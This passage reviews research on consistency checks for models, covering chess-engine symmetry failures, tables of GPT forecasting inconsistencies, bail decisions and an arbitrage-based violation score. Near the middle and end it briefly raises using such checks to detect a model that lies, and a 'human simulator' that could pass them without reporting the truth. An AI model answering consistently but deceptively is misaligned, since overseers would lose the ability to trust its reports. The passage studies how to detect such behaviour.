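The first tests used chess, where programs are far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), rotating or mirroring the board changed its score by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but after the move it recommended, the estimate fell to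 0%.

Making the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Searching for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A chess program that gave the same wrong score to a position and its mirror image would pass a check that compares the two scores.

Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. They also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

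| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities follow Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

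The instruction nearly eliminated violations of the rule it targeted but didn't reduce violations of the others. Designers can penalize violations of only a limited number of rules during training, so they need the improvement to carry over to the rest.

Legal decisions showed similar problems. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether 1,560 defendants should get bail, they found 78 whom it refused but would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

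Fluri and colleagues suggest that such tests might one day help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to give consistent answers when they are true. Christiano and colleagues had the same hope for reporters. Fluri and colleagues add that passing the tests does not show that a model is right.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate ones

Paleka and Tramèr returned to forecasting with other colleagues in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which examines whether more consistent models are also more accurate. The researchers treat a model's probabilities as prices at which it must accept bets. If the probabilities conflict, someone can place bets that make a profit whatever happens, and the violation score is the largest profit they can guarantee. For an event and its opposite with probabilities p and q, it is

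violation = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the failure threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of such pairs from forecasting sites.

They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

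| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on college exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Taken together, the rules predicted accuracy slightly better than the exam did. But the researchers tested a limited selection of forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They also cite Raj and colleagues (2023), who found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on questions about common misconceptions.

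Making a forecaster more consistent is a stronger test of whether consistency improves accuracy. The researchers built a system that asks a model several related questions, then adjusts the answers so that nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. If the model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the system changes these to about 45% and 55%. If the event is in fact very likely, 45% is further from the truth than the original 50%. With GPT-4o mini, the system reduced violations of the consistency rules it used, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

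A forecaster that always says 50% passes the rules about opposites and rewording without knowing anything. It fails the conditional rule, which requires it to give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both events happening, because it answers 0.5. The researchers expect that passing many different rules would be hard without a consistent model of the world, but a human simulator can also have such a model.

A system with several parts can also be inconsistent even when each part is reasonable on its own. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collects probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes from different language models. When three models each forecast one of the three outcomes for which party would win New York's 2026 election for governor, they gave 83%, 26% and 24%, a total of 133%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% would remove the contradiction, but the result would still depend on which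 model had forecast which party.
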